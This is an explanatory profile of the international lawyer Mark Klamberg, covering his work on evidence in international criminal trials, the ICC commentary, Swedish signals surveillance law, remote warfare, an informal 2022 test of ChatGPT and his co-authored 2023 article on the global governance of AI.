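# Mark Klamberg: his work in international law and on the governance of AI

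## Education, posts and field of law

Mark Klamberg is professor of public international law at Stockholm University and Vice Dean of its Faculty of Law. His main subject is international criminal law, under which courts try individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar acts. He became known in this field for a long study of how international courts handle evidence and for a commentary on the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In 2023 he also published two articles on artificial intelligence, one with five co-authors on how states and international bodies govern it, and one written alone on its use in military command.

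Klamberg's field, international criminal law, bears on AI governance partly because of war. Armed forces have software that picks out possible targets and advises commanders, and the law of war already limits what a commander may attack. When an attack planned with this software kills the wrong people, someone has to work out whether anyone committed a crime, and Klamberg has worked on questions of that kind for most of his career. AI governance also raises problems that have little to do with criminal law. AI companies operate across borders, so a government that wants to control them soon needs the help of other governments. This leads to treaties, competing institutions and states that refuse to join, all of which are familiar to international lawyers from trade, arms control and the environment.

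The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank where Klamberg holds a fellowship, lists "regulation of artificial intelligence" as one of his three fields of expertise on its biographical page, *Mark Klamberg*. The other two are international criminal justice and national security law. The staff profile from his employer, Stockholm University's *Mark Klamberg*, gives AI less prominence. Its summary of his writing ranges from international criminal law to surveillance and privacy, and AI appears only further down, among the individual publications and projects.

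### From Lund to the Stockholm chair

Klamberg has spent most of his academic life at Stockholm University, where he also took a bachelor's degree in political science. His law degree is from Lund University. His master's degree (LL.M.), from a human rights institute in Lund, covered refugee law, human rights law and the law of war, according to the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Mark Klamberg* page. Before his academic posts he clerked at the district court in Blekinge, Sweden, and at the ICC, according to *TOAEP authors*, a directory from the Centre for International Law Research and Policy (CILRAP), which publishes much of his work. He therefore had experience of research and drafting at the ICC before he wrote a commentary on its statute.

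His earliest listed publications are two articles about Iraq for the 2003 and 2004 yearbooks of the Swedish national encyclopedia. By 2007 he was writing with Reinhold Gallmetzer about individual responsibility before the ICC and the UN's temporary tribunals, and he has stayed in that field since. He completed his doctorate at Stockholm in 2012 with a thesis on evidence in international criminal procedure.

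From 2013 to 2015 he was associate professor at Uppsala University, where he taught public international law and also taught master's students in human rights and humanitarian action. He spent 2018–2019 at Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow of the Institute of European and Comparative Law and belonged to the Senior Common Room of Christ Church, an Oxford college. His home faculty, the Stockholm University Faculty of Law, had a standing collaboration with Oxford. The faculty's annual report, *Verksamhetsberättelse 2018*, lists him as one of two Stockholm lawyers who went there as postdoctoral fellows that year.

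Klamberg became a professor between the start of 2019 and September 2020. The annual report for 2018 gives his title as docent, a Swedish rank below professor, and he was not among the four colleagues whom the faculty promoted to professor that year. By September 2020 he was a professor and the scientific coordinator of a volume of 21 articles on war crimes cases and related trials in the Nordic countries. The publisher's page, Lawpub's *Investigation and Prosecution in Scandinavia of International Crimes*, calls him "Professor Mark Klamberg".

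### Present posts

He is now head of subject for public international law and Vice Dean at Stockholm University. The vice deanship is the newer post, since an earlier version of his university profile, also titled *Mark Klamberg*, lists him as head of subject but not as Vice Dean. He runs the general course in public international law, which law students take in their fifth semester, and an advanced course in international criminal law. He is also deputy director of the Stockholm Centre for International Law and Justice. The centre dates from February 2012, and its page *About the centre* includes research on how international law relates to international politics among its founding missions.

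Several of his outside posts concern courts. He is a member of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Each member state may nominate up to four people to a list from which states can choose arbitrators to settle a dispute, as the court has no sitting judges. He is also an expert to the Consultative Council at Ukraine's National School of Judges, where he advises on war crimes trials in Ukrainian courts. The Atlantic Council describes this work as part of a US Agency for International Development programme. The US government closed the agency in 2025, so the arrangement may have changed. He is also available for the fact-finding missions that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe sends under its "Moscow mechanism" when states raise concerns about human rights in one of its members. In Sweden he has contributed to government inquiries, and he has worked as a consultant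 and given expert testimony in connection with trials there and at the ICC.

His American posts are less clear because the sources differ. His Atlantic Council fellowship is with its Strategic Litigation Project and does not require him to live in Washington, though the council's undated page describes him as living there. Stockholm's newest profile lists him as scholar-in-residence at American University's law school. Lawfare's *Mark Klamberg*, an author page at an American outlet on law and national security, lists him as a visiting professor at the same university. The Atlantic Council places him in that university's School of International Service and adds a connection with George Mason University. He may have held these positions one after another. The Stockholm Centre for International Law and Justice announced an invitation-only event on AI policy that he organised with the Swedish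 Embassy in Washington for 13 September 2024. Its panels covered labour markets, defence and health care.

### The law he works in

Public international law binds states and international organisations in their dealings with each other, and individuals in some matters. Its rules come mainly from treaties and from custom, meaning practice that states follow because they regard it as obligatory. There is no world parliament to enact the rules or world police force to enforce them. If one country's navy sinks another country's fishing boat, the dispute is between the two states, and the usual remedy is compensation from one to the other.

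International criminal law holds individuals responsible, including those who give the orders. It covers four crimes. Genocide is the attempt to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder or torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. War crimes are serious violations of the law of war. Aggression is committed by leaders of a state who wage a manifestly illegal war.

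The Rome Statute, adopted in 1998 and in force since 2002, defines these crimes and sets out the ICC's procedure. The court can normally act only if the crime took place on the territory of a member state, the suspect is a national of one, or the UN Security Council refers the situation to it. Even then, it must defer to a state that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting the case itself. National courts therefore handle many of these cases, and some try foreigners for crimes committed abroad, under universal jurisdiction. For example, Swedish courts convicted Hamid Noury for his part in the mass execution of prisoners in Iran in 1988, but Sweden released him in 2024 in a prisoner exchange with Tehran. Klamberg's policy brief on the affair is titled *Universal Jurisdiction Under Threat of Hostage-Taking*.

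International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, limits how wars are fought. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Three of its duties matter most in discussing machines on the battlefield.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants, military objects, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. A drone crew that sees a tank and a bus of refugees on the same road may fire only at the tank.

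Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are close by. Suppose an army wants to bomb a small ammunition store next to an inhabited block of flats. The attack is unlawful if the attacker expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. There is no formula for weighing lives against ammunition, so a commander has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

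Under the principle of precaution, an attacker must take every feasible step to spare civilians. If a bridge carries commuters by day and only military lorries by night, and a night raid would be just as effective, the attacker should wait until dark.

All three duties apply before the weapon is fired, and the attacker must meet them using the information available at the time. Software that supplies that information or makes the choice is therefore used at the point when the law requires a judgement.

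A breach of IHL is not automatically a crime, so an army can break the law of war without any of its officers having committed a crime that the International Criminal Court could try. Under the Rome Statute, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the person who launched it knew that the harm to civilians would be *clearly* excessive, which is a higher bar than the one in IHL. The statute also does not list failure to take precautions as a separate war crime.

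### What he has published

Stockholm University lists 82 publications by Klamberg. Judging by their titles, about half concern international crimes and the courts that deal with them. Another ten concern surveillance, privacy or the handling of personal data, a subject he took up in 2009 with two articles on signals intelligence in Sweden. Smaller groups concern the UN Security Council and states of emergency.

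Only two of the 82 entries are about AI: the jointly written *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and *Regulatory Choices at the Advent of Gig Warfare*, the article on military command. Two older book chapters are on related subjects. One, from 2014, has "autonomous robots" in its title, and the other, from 2017, is in a handbook on remote warfare. Even counting these chapters, AI and autonomous machines account for about one entry in twenty.

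The count is rough because a foreword and a monograph each count as one entry. Five of the entries on privacy and data are chapters for successive editions of a single Swedish textbook, while the 2,219-page second edition of the ICC commentary is one entry. Counting pages instead would make the AI share even smaller.

None of Klamberg's nine listed publications from 2025 and 2026 has AI in the title. They include a 2026 article on the meaning of genocide in armed conflict, another on war crimes trials before Ukrainian courts, a chapter on Sweden's use of universal jurisdiction and the seventh edition of *Sverige och folkrätten*, a leading Swedish textbook on international law, which he writes with three colleagues. Klamberg, Svanberg and Rönnelid (2026) edited *Reconstructing Power and Hegemony in Public International Law*, a collection on world order in honour of Pål Wrange, the director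 of the Stockholm centre. Klamberg's own chapter covers the uses and misuses of history in international criminal justice. He remains a scholar of international crimes who has also written on AI, and the two articles of 2023 did not mark a change of career.

### Law and political science

Klamberg's degree in political science influenced his work. In 2015 he published a 182-page book, *Power and Law in the International Society*, which treats the study of international relations as a sociology of international law. International relations is the branch of political science that studies how states behave towards one another. The sociology of law studies where rules come from, whom they serve and whether people obey them. Sociologists ask these questions about the law within a country, but much of the research that could answer them for the law between countries already exists in political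 science departments.

Klamberg's work on the UN Security Council uses both legal interpretation and empirical data. Under the UN Charter, the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace, and Klamberg has written in law reviews about what may legally count as such a threat. In 2022, he and the political scientist Magnus Lundgren published an article in the *British Journal of Political Science* on which wars the Council actually takes up. In 2025, the two of them and Karin Sundström presented a dataset of the explanations that Council members gave for their votes between 1989 and 2019. Klamberg also teaches a course on socio-legal and empirical methods to doctoral students in law.

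The same interest appears in his writing on criminal courts. The title of a 2020 chapter on hegemony in international criminal justice includes rebels, the vanquished, rogue states and scapegoats. The word "hegemony" suggests the question of whether powerful states escape the rules that courts apply to weaker ones, and the text of a statute cannot settle that question.

This side of his work, more than the criminal law, probably brought him to the governance of AI. Lundgren is one of his five co-authors on the 2023 article, and the two had been writing together since a study of emergency powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Two of the others, the political scientists Jonas Tallberg and Eva Erman, sit with him on the board of the Stockholm Centre for International Law and Justice, as the centre's *Board and Network* shows. The 2023 article was published in *International Studies Review*, a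 journal of international relations, while the one he wrote alone was published in the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*.

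## Evidence in international criminal trials and the Rome Statute

Klamberg's doctoral thesis, *Evidence in International Criminal Procedure* (2012), is about how judges in international trials find out what happened, and why it is so hard to write one code of procedure for all such trials. He compared the Nuremberg and Tokyo military tribunals, the tribunals the UN set up in the 1990s for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and the ICC. For each, he looked at how evidence is collected, disclosed to the other side and presented in court, and how judges decide what it proves. The study came out in 2013 as a 580-page book, *Evidence in International Criminal Trials*.

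The book's subtitle is *Confronting Legal Gaps and the Reconstruction of Disputed Events*, and one of those gaps is in the Rome Statute's treatment of evidence. Article 66 requires judges to be convinced of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Article 74 requires them to base their decision on their evaluation of the evidence and the entire proceedings, and the court's rules allow them to assess the evidence freely. But these provisions give almost no guidance on how a judge should get from a mass of testimony, satellite images and intercepted calls to the finding that a particular colonel gave a particular order.

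The gap exists partly because the states negotiating the treaty mixed the procedure of common-law countries such as England and the United States with that of continental Europe. *Evidence Assessment at the ICC* (2021), the Stockholm Centre for International Law and Justice's notice for a seminar with the researcher Jeremy Hall, calls the result a "difficult and ambiguous compromise" that leaves the rules for evaluating evidence uncertain.

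The facts are also harder to establish than in most domestic trials. The crimes took place during a war, often years earlier, in a country that investigators may be unable to enter. Much of the evidence comes from people other than police officers, such as soldiers, activists and sometimes the perpetrators.

### Admitting evidence and weighing it

A court admits evidence when it allows it into the case, and evaluates evidence when it decides what it proves. Suppose a villager films soldiers on her phone an hour before a massacre. The judges may admit the video because it is relevant, and later conclude that it proves very little because nobody can tell which unit the soldiers belonged to.

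Legal systems rely on different stages of this process. In *Evidentiary Matters in the Context of Investigating and Prosecuting International Crimes*, a 2020 article, Klamberg explains that common-law countries developed strict rules on admitting evidence because juries decide the facts, and lawyers feared that jurors would rely on hearsay and other unreliable material. Continental courts admit more evidence because they use professional judges, whom lawyers regard as less open to prejudice.

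Continental lawyers also have a historical reason to distrust fixed rules of evidence. Medieval law fixed in advance the weight of each type of evidence. One witness, for example, counted as no witness. Courts often lacked the corroboration they needed, so they turned to confessions, many of which officials obtained by torture. Modern Swedish courts instead follow the principle of free evaluation, under which the judge decides how much weight each piece of evidence has in the case.

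International criminal courts have no juries, and Klamberg shows that they have largely adopted the continental principle of admitting evidence generously and weighing all of it together. Evaluation is therefore the decisive stage, although it has the fewest rules.

The ICC has not settled the boundary between the two stages. Some trial chambers have ruled on the admissibility of each item during the trial, while others have let the parties submit nearly everything and assessed relevance and reliability in the final judgment. The court's judges discussed their practice at a retreat in 2021 and wrote a model direction for trials, but they placed it in a confidential annex to their manual. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, objects that outsiders can only guess at what the judges agreed and why.

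Phones and social media have added to the problem. Klamberg's 2020 article covers cases in which armed groups filmed their own acts for propaganda and prosecutors then used the films against them. Such videos are usually easy to admit, but judges still have to determine who handled the file, whether anyone altered it, and what happened outside the frame. McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) studied how ICC judges regard such recordings. They expect the recordings to matter in future cases but note that few trials have yet relied on them extensively.

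### Proof beyond reasonable doubt

The standard of proof at the ICC rises with each stage of a case. The prosecutor needs a "reasonable basis" to open an investigation. The judges need "reasonable grounds" to believe that a suspect committed a crime before they issue an arrest warrant, and "substantial grounds" to send the case to trial. Only a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecutor carries the burden of proof throughout, so the accused can be acquitted without proving anything.

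These phrases are hard to define. In *Epistemological Controversies and Evaluation of Evidence in International Criminal Trials* (2019), a chapter for an Oxford handbook, Klamberg discusses the dispute over whether the standard for conviction is subjective or objective. The subjective view requires the judge to be personally convinced, while the objective view requires evidence strong enough to convince any reasonable person. The wording of Article 66 gives some support to both views, since the court must be "convinced" but the doubt must be "reasonable".

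The chapter also covers the use of mathematics. Convicting whenever guilt was at least 95% probable would give judges a common threshold, but they would have to invent most of the figures needed to calculate that probability. There are no statistics, for example, on how often colonels in radio contact with an artillery battery have ordered it to shell a hospital.

Jean-Pierre Bemba's acquittal in 2018 shows how much depends on the standard. ICC trial judges had convicted Bemba, a former vice-president of the Democratic Republic of Congo, over murders, rapes and pillaging by his troops in the Central African Republic. The appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two, divided partly over how far they should defer to the trial judges' findings of fact. Völkerrechtsblog's *Towards an International Criminal Evidence* treats the judgment as proof that cracks in the court's earlier case law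 had become "a gaping chasm".

Yvonne McDermott Rees, a law scholar then at Swansea University, argues in *Proving International Crimes* that more than two decades of modern international trials have produced no consistent approach to weighing evidence. Some scholars blame the witnesses for unreliable findings. *Strengthening the Evaluation of Evidence in International Criminal Trials* also points to the judges, who must work through an enormous record and disagree about how to do it.

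### The alternative hypothesis method and robustness

Klamberg proposes that judges follow explicit steps. In *Evidence in International Criminal Trials*, he calls one of them the exclusion of every reasonable hypothesis of innocence. He wrote a separate article on this step, *The alternative hypothesis approach, robustness and international criminal justice* (2015), which argues for a "combined approach" to evaluation. His university publication list gives the article's title with "method" instead of "approach".

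In outline, the judges first break the charge down into the facts that the prosecutor has to prove. They then consider other explanations of the same evidence under which the accused would be innocent. The defence may offer these, but the judges should also look for them, because the accused has no duty to supply one. Next, the judges compare each explanation with the whole record and look for evidence that fits the charge but not the alternative. They can convict if they can rule out every reasonable alternative, but if one remains, there is a reasonable doubt.

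The comparison is important because evidence can fit the charge perfectly and still prove little, if it would look the same were the accused innocent. A judge who only collects support for the prosecutor's account may therefore grow more certain without learning anything that separates guilt from innocence. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges adopted a similar rule for circumstantial evidence in 2001, holding that guilt must be the only reasonable conclusion.

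In a hypothetical case, a prosecutor charges a colonel with ordering an artillery attack on a hospital. Ten shells hit the building, a battery under the colonel's command fired them, and he was in radio contact with the battery that night. The defence replies that the battery was aiming at an enemy mortar 200 metres away and missed. All of the evidence so far also fits this explanation.

The judges then read in the battery's log that its first two shells landed beside the mortar, and that the crew then moved their aim to the hospital and kept it there for ten rounds. A miss does not explain that, so the judges can reject the defence's account and find that somebody attacked the hospital on purpose.

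But the charge is that the colonel ordered the attack. The officer in charge of the battery could have changed the target himself. The radio log shows a two-minute call from the colonel, but there is no recording of what he said. Unless other evidence rules out the possibility that the officer changed the target on his own, the judges must acquit the colonel of ordering the attack, even if they are certain the attack was a crime. They might still consider whether he failed to prevent or punish it, which is a different basis of responsibility with its own requirements.

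Robustness concerns a weakness that this test can miss. Klamberg introduced the concept in the 2013 book to discuss the quantity of evidence, alongside concepts that deal with its quality. Suppose a soldier testifies that he heard the colonel give the order, and the judges find him entirely believable. His testimony is high-quality evidence and seems to rule out the rival explanation, but if it is the only evidence, a single new document could overturn the finding. If five unconnected witnesses and a recording all support the finding, one new document is much less likely to change it. Only the second finding is robust, even though the probability of guilt might look equally high in both cases.

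### Objections to the method

Some lawyers doubt that judges should assess each item of evidence separately. A judge who examines ten weak items one by one may dismiss each, although together they would have made a strong case. Judges have disagreed about this in several courts. McDermott found the same dispute between "piecemeal" and "holistic" evaluation at the UN-backed court that tried Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia, although that court followed a more inquisitorial procedure.

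The objection applies to a judge who discards each item of evidence before looking at the next. It applies less to the alternative hypothesis method, because a rival explanation has to account for the whole record. In the invented case, the judges can reject the claim of a miss only by considering the log together with the damage to the hospital. Klamberg also presents the method as one of several analytical steps, so the evaluation does not depend on it alone.

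A harder problem is that judges can only exclude explanations that somebody has thought of. The legal philosopher Hylke Jellema addresses this in *Reasonable Doubt, Robust Evidential Probability and the Unknown* (2023), which presents a general theory of criminal proof. Jellema argues that proof beyond reasonable doubt requires judges to be sufficiently certain that they have not missed information pointing to innocence. How certain they can be depends on evidence about the state of their own knowledge, including whether the competing explanations are detailed enough.

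Robustness is a partial answer, because a court with a great deal of evidence has had more chances to come across something unexpected. But Jellema's argument also suggests that quantity is a rough measure, since ten thousand pages from one side's intelligence service may all omit the same things. A court would need to know how investigators searched and where they did not look. In wartime cases those gaps can be large, and judges often cannot fill them.

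### The commentary on the Rome Statute

Klamberg's other large contribution to the field is the *Commentary on the Law of the ICC*, a reference work that explains the Rome Statute and the court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence one provision at a time. Lawyers use such commentaries to find out what a phrase means, where it came from and how judges have applied it. Klamberg is the chief editor and wrote several of the entries.

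The 2017 edition on the Statute had 819 pages. The Case Matrix Network published a separate commentary on the Rules that June. Klamberg worked with Jonas Nilsson and Antonio Angotti on the second edition, in 2023. The part on the Statute grew to 2,219 pages in two volumes, with another 977 pages on the Rules. All of it is free to read online, which matters to lawyers in countries where libraries may be unable to afford a commentary of this size.

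Klamberg analysed Article 69(7) of the Rome Statute in his 2013 book and again in 2020. Under this provision, judges must exclude evidence obtained by violating the Statute or human rights if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence's reliability, or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. A prosecutor with a secretly recorded phone call cannot tell from this wording whether the judges will admit it.

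The earlier tribunals' cases are a useful guide because those tribunals worked under a similar rule. In the trial of Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez, the judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal admitted calls that one side in the war had intercepted from its enemy. In the *Brđanin* case they admitted intercepts even assuming that Bosnian officials had recorded them illegally, and explained that disciplining national police was not the tribunal's job. Klamberg concludes that the courts distinguish minor infractions from serious violations of the defendant's rights, such as obtaining a statement by torture. The prosecutor with the phone call therefore has a fairly good chance of getting it admitted.

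Klamberg's students use the commentary in the same way. The reading list for the war crimes lecture in his international criminal law course includes a textbook chapter and the commentary on Article 8. The list for his seminar on how prosecutors choose cases includes the commentary on Articles 16, 17 and 53. Stockholm University's *International Criminal Law* page still lists the commentary as course literature in 2026.

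### A test of ChatGPT in December 2022

On 21 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the teachers at Klamberg's law faculty were discussing how to handle students who used it for take-home exams and essays. Klamberg tried it on a research question from his thesis and described the results in a message to the other teachers, which he also published on his blog as *The use of ChatGPT in student work at Law Faculties* (2022).

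Klamberg first asked for a 3,000-word explanation of how the ICC evaluates evidence "with a doctrinal approach". The answer was mostly about which evidence the court may admit. The part on evaluation reminded him of medieval legal proof, with its fixed rules on how much weight evidence carries. He found the terminology correct but the content "completely wrong, repetitive and in essence BS". The answer also presented phrases as quotations from the Rome Statute, including a requirement that evidence be "reasonably believed to be reliable", which the treaty does not contain.

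In the second version, Klamberg asked how the court evaluates evidence "when it determines the guilt of a defendant". This answer covered the burden of proof, reasonable doubt and the credibility of witnesses, without discussing admissibility. He judged it better, with fewer errors, but still superficial. It gave "probable cause", an American term, as the test for opening a case at the ICC. Neither answer cited sources or came close to the length he had asked for.

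This informal trial tested one early system with two prompts, so it does not show what later models can do. Klamberg expected the weaknesses to disappear. He told his colleagues that requiring references would work against ChatGPT "in the short term", but that such services would soon be able to handle citations, and take-home exams would then have to be dropped. Later chatbots could search for sources and cite them. Klamberg also doubted that software or teachers could reliably detect AI-written text. As an alternative, he suggested that teachers welcome the tools and grade what students added to the output.

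He put the suggestion into practice within weeks. In his spring 2023 course on international criminal law, students could use ChatGPT for their essay and for their written submission in a mock trial if they followed written instructions. Klamberg and Fakih (2023) set out these instructions in *Course guide, International Criminal Law 15 credits Spring 2023*, in a version updated that December. Students had to hand in their questions with the full text that ChatGPT produced, highlight in yellow whatever they had used, and explain in half a page to a page how they had worked with the tool.

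Students could even paste in passages from ChatGPT if they identified them in a footnote and found proper sources for the content. Students who concealed their use of the tool would face a formal complaint for plagiarism, while those who disclosed it but added no sources risked a lower grade or a fail. The guide also warned that small changes to a question could greatly affect the quality of the answer, as Klamberg had found in his own test.

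Few students seem to have taken up the offer. Klamberg's report on the spring course, *Kursrapport* (2023), has a survey attached that 11 of the 37 students who finished the course had answered. Two of them had used ChatGPT, to find an essay topic or narrow down their research. Of the nine who gave an opinion on the instructions, eight found them adequate and one found them too permissive. The survey is weak evidence of how many students used the tool, because so few answered and undeclared use counted as plagiarism.

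The larger change was a supervised exam, which Klamberg introduced in spring 2024. It was worth 40 of the 100 points, the same as the essay. He had already found it hard to judge students when the essay largely decided the grade, and he wrote in the same report that the arrival of ChatGPT made a supervised exam more necessary. The rules on ChatGPT stayed in place, and an undated course guide from Stockholm University includes both the rules and the exam.

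## From surveillance and drones to the global governance of AI

Klamberg wrote about computers that sort people's communications more than a decade before his two articles on AI. In June 2008, while he was a doctoral candidate, the Swedish parliament passed a law that required telephone and internet companies to hand over all traffic crossing the border to the FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence agency. An email between two people in Stockholm may travel through Germany or the United States, so the law also affected Swedes writing to each other. Klamberg (2008), in *Wiretapping*, objected that the agency could put a citizen under surveillance without a suspicion of crime or a court order. The government replied to its critics that the FRA would monitor "phenomena" and not individuals, and Klamberg accused it of "doublethink".

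A revolt within the governing parties led to a deal in September 2008 that changed the law on 15 points. Among other things, a new court would have to approve the surveillance in advance.

### Signals surveillance in Sweden

Klamberg's two 2009 articles explain what an agency can learn from this traffic. One appeared in a Swedish law journal. The other, which he wrote in English in 2008, assessed the Swedish law under the European Convention on Human Rights. It came out in 2010 in a yearbook dated 2009. He later quoted the main passages of both in a blog post, Klamberg (2013), *NSA använder sannolikhetsvärden för att rikta signalspaning*.

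Traffic data record who contacts whom, and when, but not the content of the messages. The Swedish government had said that analysing these data would show who was communicating "and why", without explaining how a list of calls could reveal a reason. Klamberg explained that an agency first finds out who is in contact and how often. From this it can judge whether the people form a fixed group or a loose network, who leads them, and whether their contacts coincide with events it knows about from other sources. Encryption does not prevent this analysis, because it hides only the content. Klamberg added that conclusions from traffic data alone are uncertain and that agencies should treat them with caution.

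The English article also covers data mining, the automated search of large collections of data. Here Klamberg relied on a report by the US National Research Council. In subject-based data mining, an analyst starts with one suspect and looks for connected people, payments and journeys, as a detective would. In pattern-based data mining, a computer searches everybody's records for patterns that might indicate terrorism. The council concluded that computers could not identify terrorists in this way, because unusual patterns come from innocent activity far more often than from terrorism.

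Suppose, for illustration, that a program searches the records of ten million people, 100 of whom are terrorists. It flags 99 of the terrorists and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It still flags about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in a thousand is a terrorist. Because of such false positives, the council thought pattern-based mining was useful mainly for helping people decide where to look.

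Klamberg wrote the 2013 post after reading a review of a book about the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of the FRA. According to the review, the agency's computers gave each potential target a probability score, and the agency needed one more piece of evidence before it collected information on that person. Klamberg wrote that he had been trying to draw attention to this combination of link analysis, probability scores and automation. He did not call it AI, so connecting it with his later work is an inference. But lawyers now face a very similar question about AI in policing and war, namely how much a person must add before the state acts on a computer's output.

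In *A Paradigm Shift in Swedish Electronic Surveillance Law*, a reprint of his update to the English article, Klamberg (2015) traces the new laws to changes in technology, perceived threats, the interpretation of human rights and the ownership of telephone networks. He concludes that signals intelligence had shifted its focus from foreign armies to terrorists and criminal networks. He also finds that the agencies read few messages compared with the mass of traffic data they collect and store.

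The European Court of Human Rights reviewed the Swedish law in *Case of Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021) and found a violation of the right to private life. In *Big Brother’s Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021), published on Verfassungsblog, Klamberg argued that Sweden could fix the three faults the judges had found, but that the judges had missed larger ones. In 2009, one strand of fibre-optic cable could carry the traffic of about 200,000 internet users, and the law set no limit on how many strands the FRA could use. The Swedish intelligence court approved search terms, which usually did not relate to a particular person. The system looked well regulated to an outsider, but Klamberg warned that law can also enable a harmful practice.

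### Drones, robots and legal gaps

Klamberg turned to new weapons in 2012 with a three-page article, "Extrajudicial execution or legitimate warfare?" (title translated), for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. The answer often depends on which body of law applies, so a drone strike that is lawful in a war could be murder outside one. In peacetime, human rights law allows the state to kill only as a last resort to protect life, while in an armed conflict an army may attack an enemy fighter who is asleep.

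He returned to the subject in 2014 with a chapter called *International Law in the Age of Asymmetrical Warfare, Virtual Cockpits and Autonomous Robots*. Asymmetrical warfare is fighting between a regular army and a much weaker opponent, whose fighters may wear no uniform and live among civilians. A virtual cockpit is a control station from which a pilot can fly a drone thousands of kilometres away. An autonomous robot could remove even the distant pilot from the decision to fire. The title groups robots with guerrilla war and drones, which suggests that Klamberg saw them as part of an existing shift toward soldiers fighting further from the people they attacked.

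*Exploiting Legal Thresholds, Fault-Lines and Gaps in the Context of Remote Warfare*, his next chapter on the subject, appeared in the *Research Handbook on Remote Warfare* (2017), edited by Jens David Ohlin. One such threshold is the level of violence at which the law of war starts to apply. Fault lines lie between bodies of law that give different answers, such as human rights law and the law of war, and gaps are matters on which no rule gives a clear answer. "Exploiting" implies that somebody gains from the uncertainty. For example, a state planning a drone strike has a reason to say it is at war, because the law of war gives it more freedom to kill.

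The 2017 chapter is only weak evidence that Klamberg was interested in AI early on. Ohlin placed it among the general chapters on remoteness and gave autonomous weapons a separate part of the book, with four chapters by other writers. Both the chapter and the 2023 articles deal with an older problem, how well existing rules fit a technology that their drafters did not foresee. Klamberg had met the same problem in the surveillance debate, when lawmakers extended rules designed for radio signals to the internet.

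### The Stockholm research project

Klamberg came to work on AI through political scientists. In December 2020 Jonas Tallberg received a grant for a project called "The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence". The grant came from a Swedish programme for research on AI in the humanities and social sciences, to which two Wallenberg foundations had committed SEK 660 million over ten years. Tallberg's project received SEK 6 million over three years, according to the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *12 humanities and social science projects in AI and autonomous systems*. This was roughly €600,000 at the time, enough for a small group of researchers.

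The group aimed to describe the international rules on AI, explain why they took the form they did and assess what they meant for justice and democracy. In Stockholm University's *Three research grants on AI and autonomous systems*, Tallberg described a plan to find out which political and economic actors had shaped the rules. The project focused on weapons, law enforcement and labour markets, where rival interests were already trying to influence regulation.

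Klamberg was probably the project's main legal specialist, since his five co-authors on the joint article all worked in political science departments. The project's page at Stockholm University, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, lists two works he wrote alone. One is the article on military command. The other is a 2021 textbook chapter on how the police and military intelligence may process personal data, which fits the law enforcement part of the project. Klamberg had published versions of that chapter since 2015, so the project did not prompt it. Neither work is about labour markets.

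Other members studied the politics and philosophy of AI governance. Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith examined what companies and civil society groups wanted from AI regulation in the European Union. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal wrote about political legitimacy and the role of technology companies.

### The joint article of 2023

In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) proposed an agenda for research in this field. Klamberg is the fifth of the six authors, who make the arguments jointly. They argued that most existing work either described AI rules or advised policymakers, and they called for more research that used theory to explain and judge the rules.

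They gave two reasons why national law would not be enough. First, AI used in one country can affect others, and a state with loose rules may gain an advantage, especially in weapons, which pressures its rivals to loosen theirs. Second, the companies that develop AI work in many countries, so a single government can control only part of what they do.

#### How law comes to cover AI

Drawing on the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, the authors described three ways the law can come to cover AI. One is for lawyers to *reinterpret* an existing rule, as when they apply the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution to autonomous weapons without changing any treaty.

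States can also make an *add-on* to an existing agreement. The article's example is the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which assumes that every moving vehicle has a driver who controls it. An amendment, which the authors date to 2015, allowed automated driving systems, such as those the driver can override or switch off, and left the rest of the convention in place.

The remaining possibility is a *new framework*, which can be a new treaty, statute or custom. The authors' example was the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote.

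Reinterpretation is quick because nobody has to negotiate a new text, but it leaves room for disagreement about what the old rule requires. A new framework can deal with AI directly, if states can agree on one. The article does not rank the three approaches.

#### Sorting the rules

The authors then suggested five dimensions for classifying the rules, building on the work of the Swedish legal scholar Peter Wahlgren and on research by Barbara Koremenos and colleagues into the design of international institutions.

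| Dimension | Example | Where the authors placed AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical | The EU's AI Act covers many uses of AI; a protocol on autonomous weapons would cover one | A mixture |
| Centralised or decentralised | Trade has the World Trade Organization at its centre; the environment has many overlapping bodies | Heavily decentralised |
| Hard or soft law | Treaties and statutes bind; recommendations and ethical principles do not | Mostly soft |
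| Private or public | Engineers' associations write technical standards; states write laws | Mainly public |
| Military or non-military | Weapons talks deal with war; most AI legislation deals with civilian life | A mixture |

"Mainly public" is the least convincing of these judgements, because the authors wrote elsewhere in the article that multinational companies and private standards bodies had prominent roles. They also cited Thomas Burri's prediction that "supersoft law", produced outside the usual forums of international law, would dominate the field.

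#### A regime complex

Because of these features, the authors called AI governance a *regime complex*, a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution or hierarchy. Kal Raustiala and David Victor had used the term in 2004 for the rules on plant genetic resources, and Peter Cihon, Maas and Luke Kemp had already applied it to AI governance.

The label fits almost any subject that lacks a central institution, so it explains little by itself. It is more useful for anticipating what may happen next. In other fields, researchers had found that early rules shaped later ones, that states and companies chose whichever forum suited them, and that parallel negotiations produced contradictory rules. Tallberg and colleagues left the question of whether the same would happen with AI to future research.

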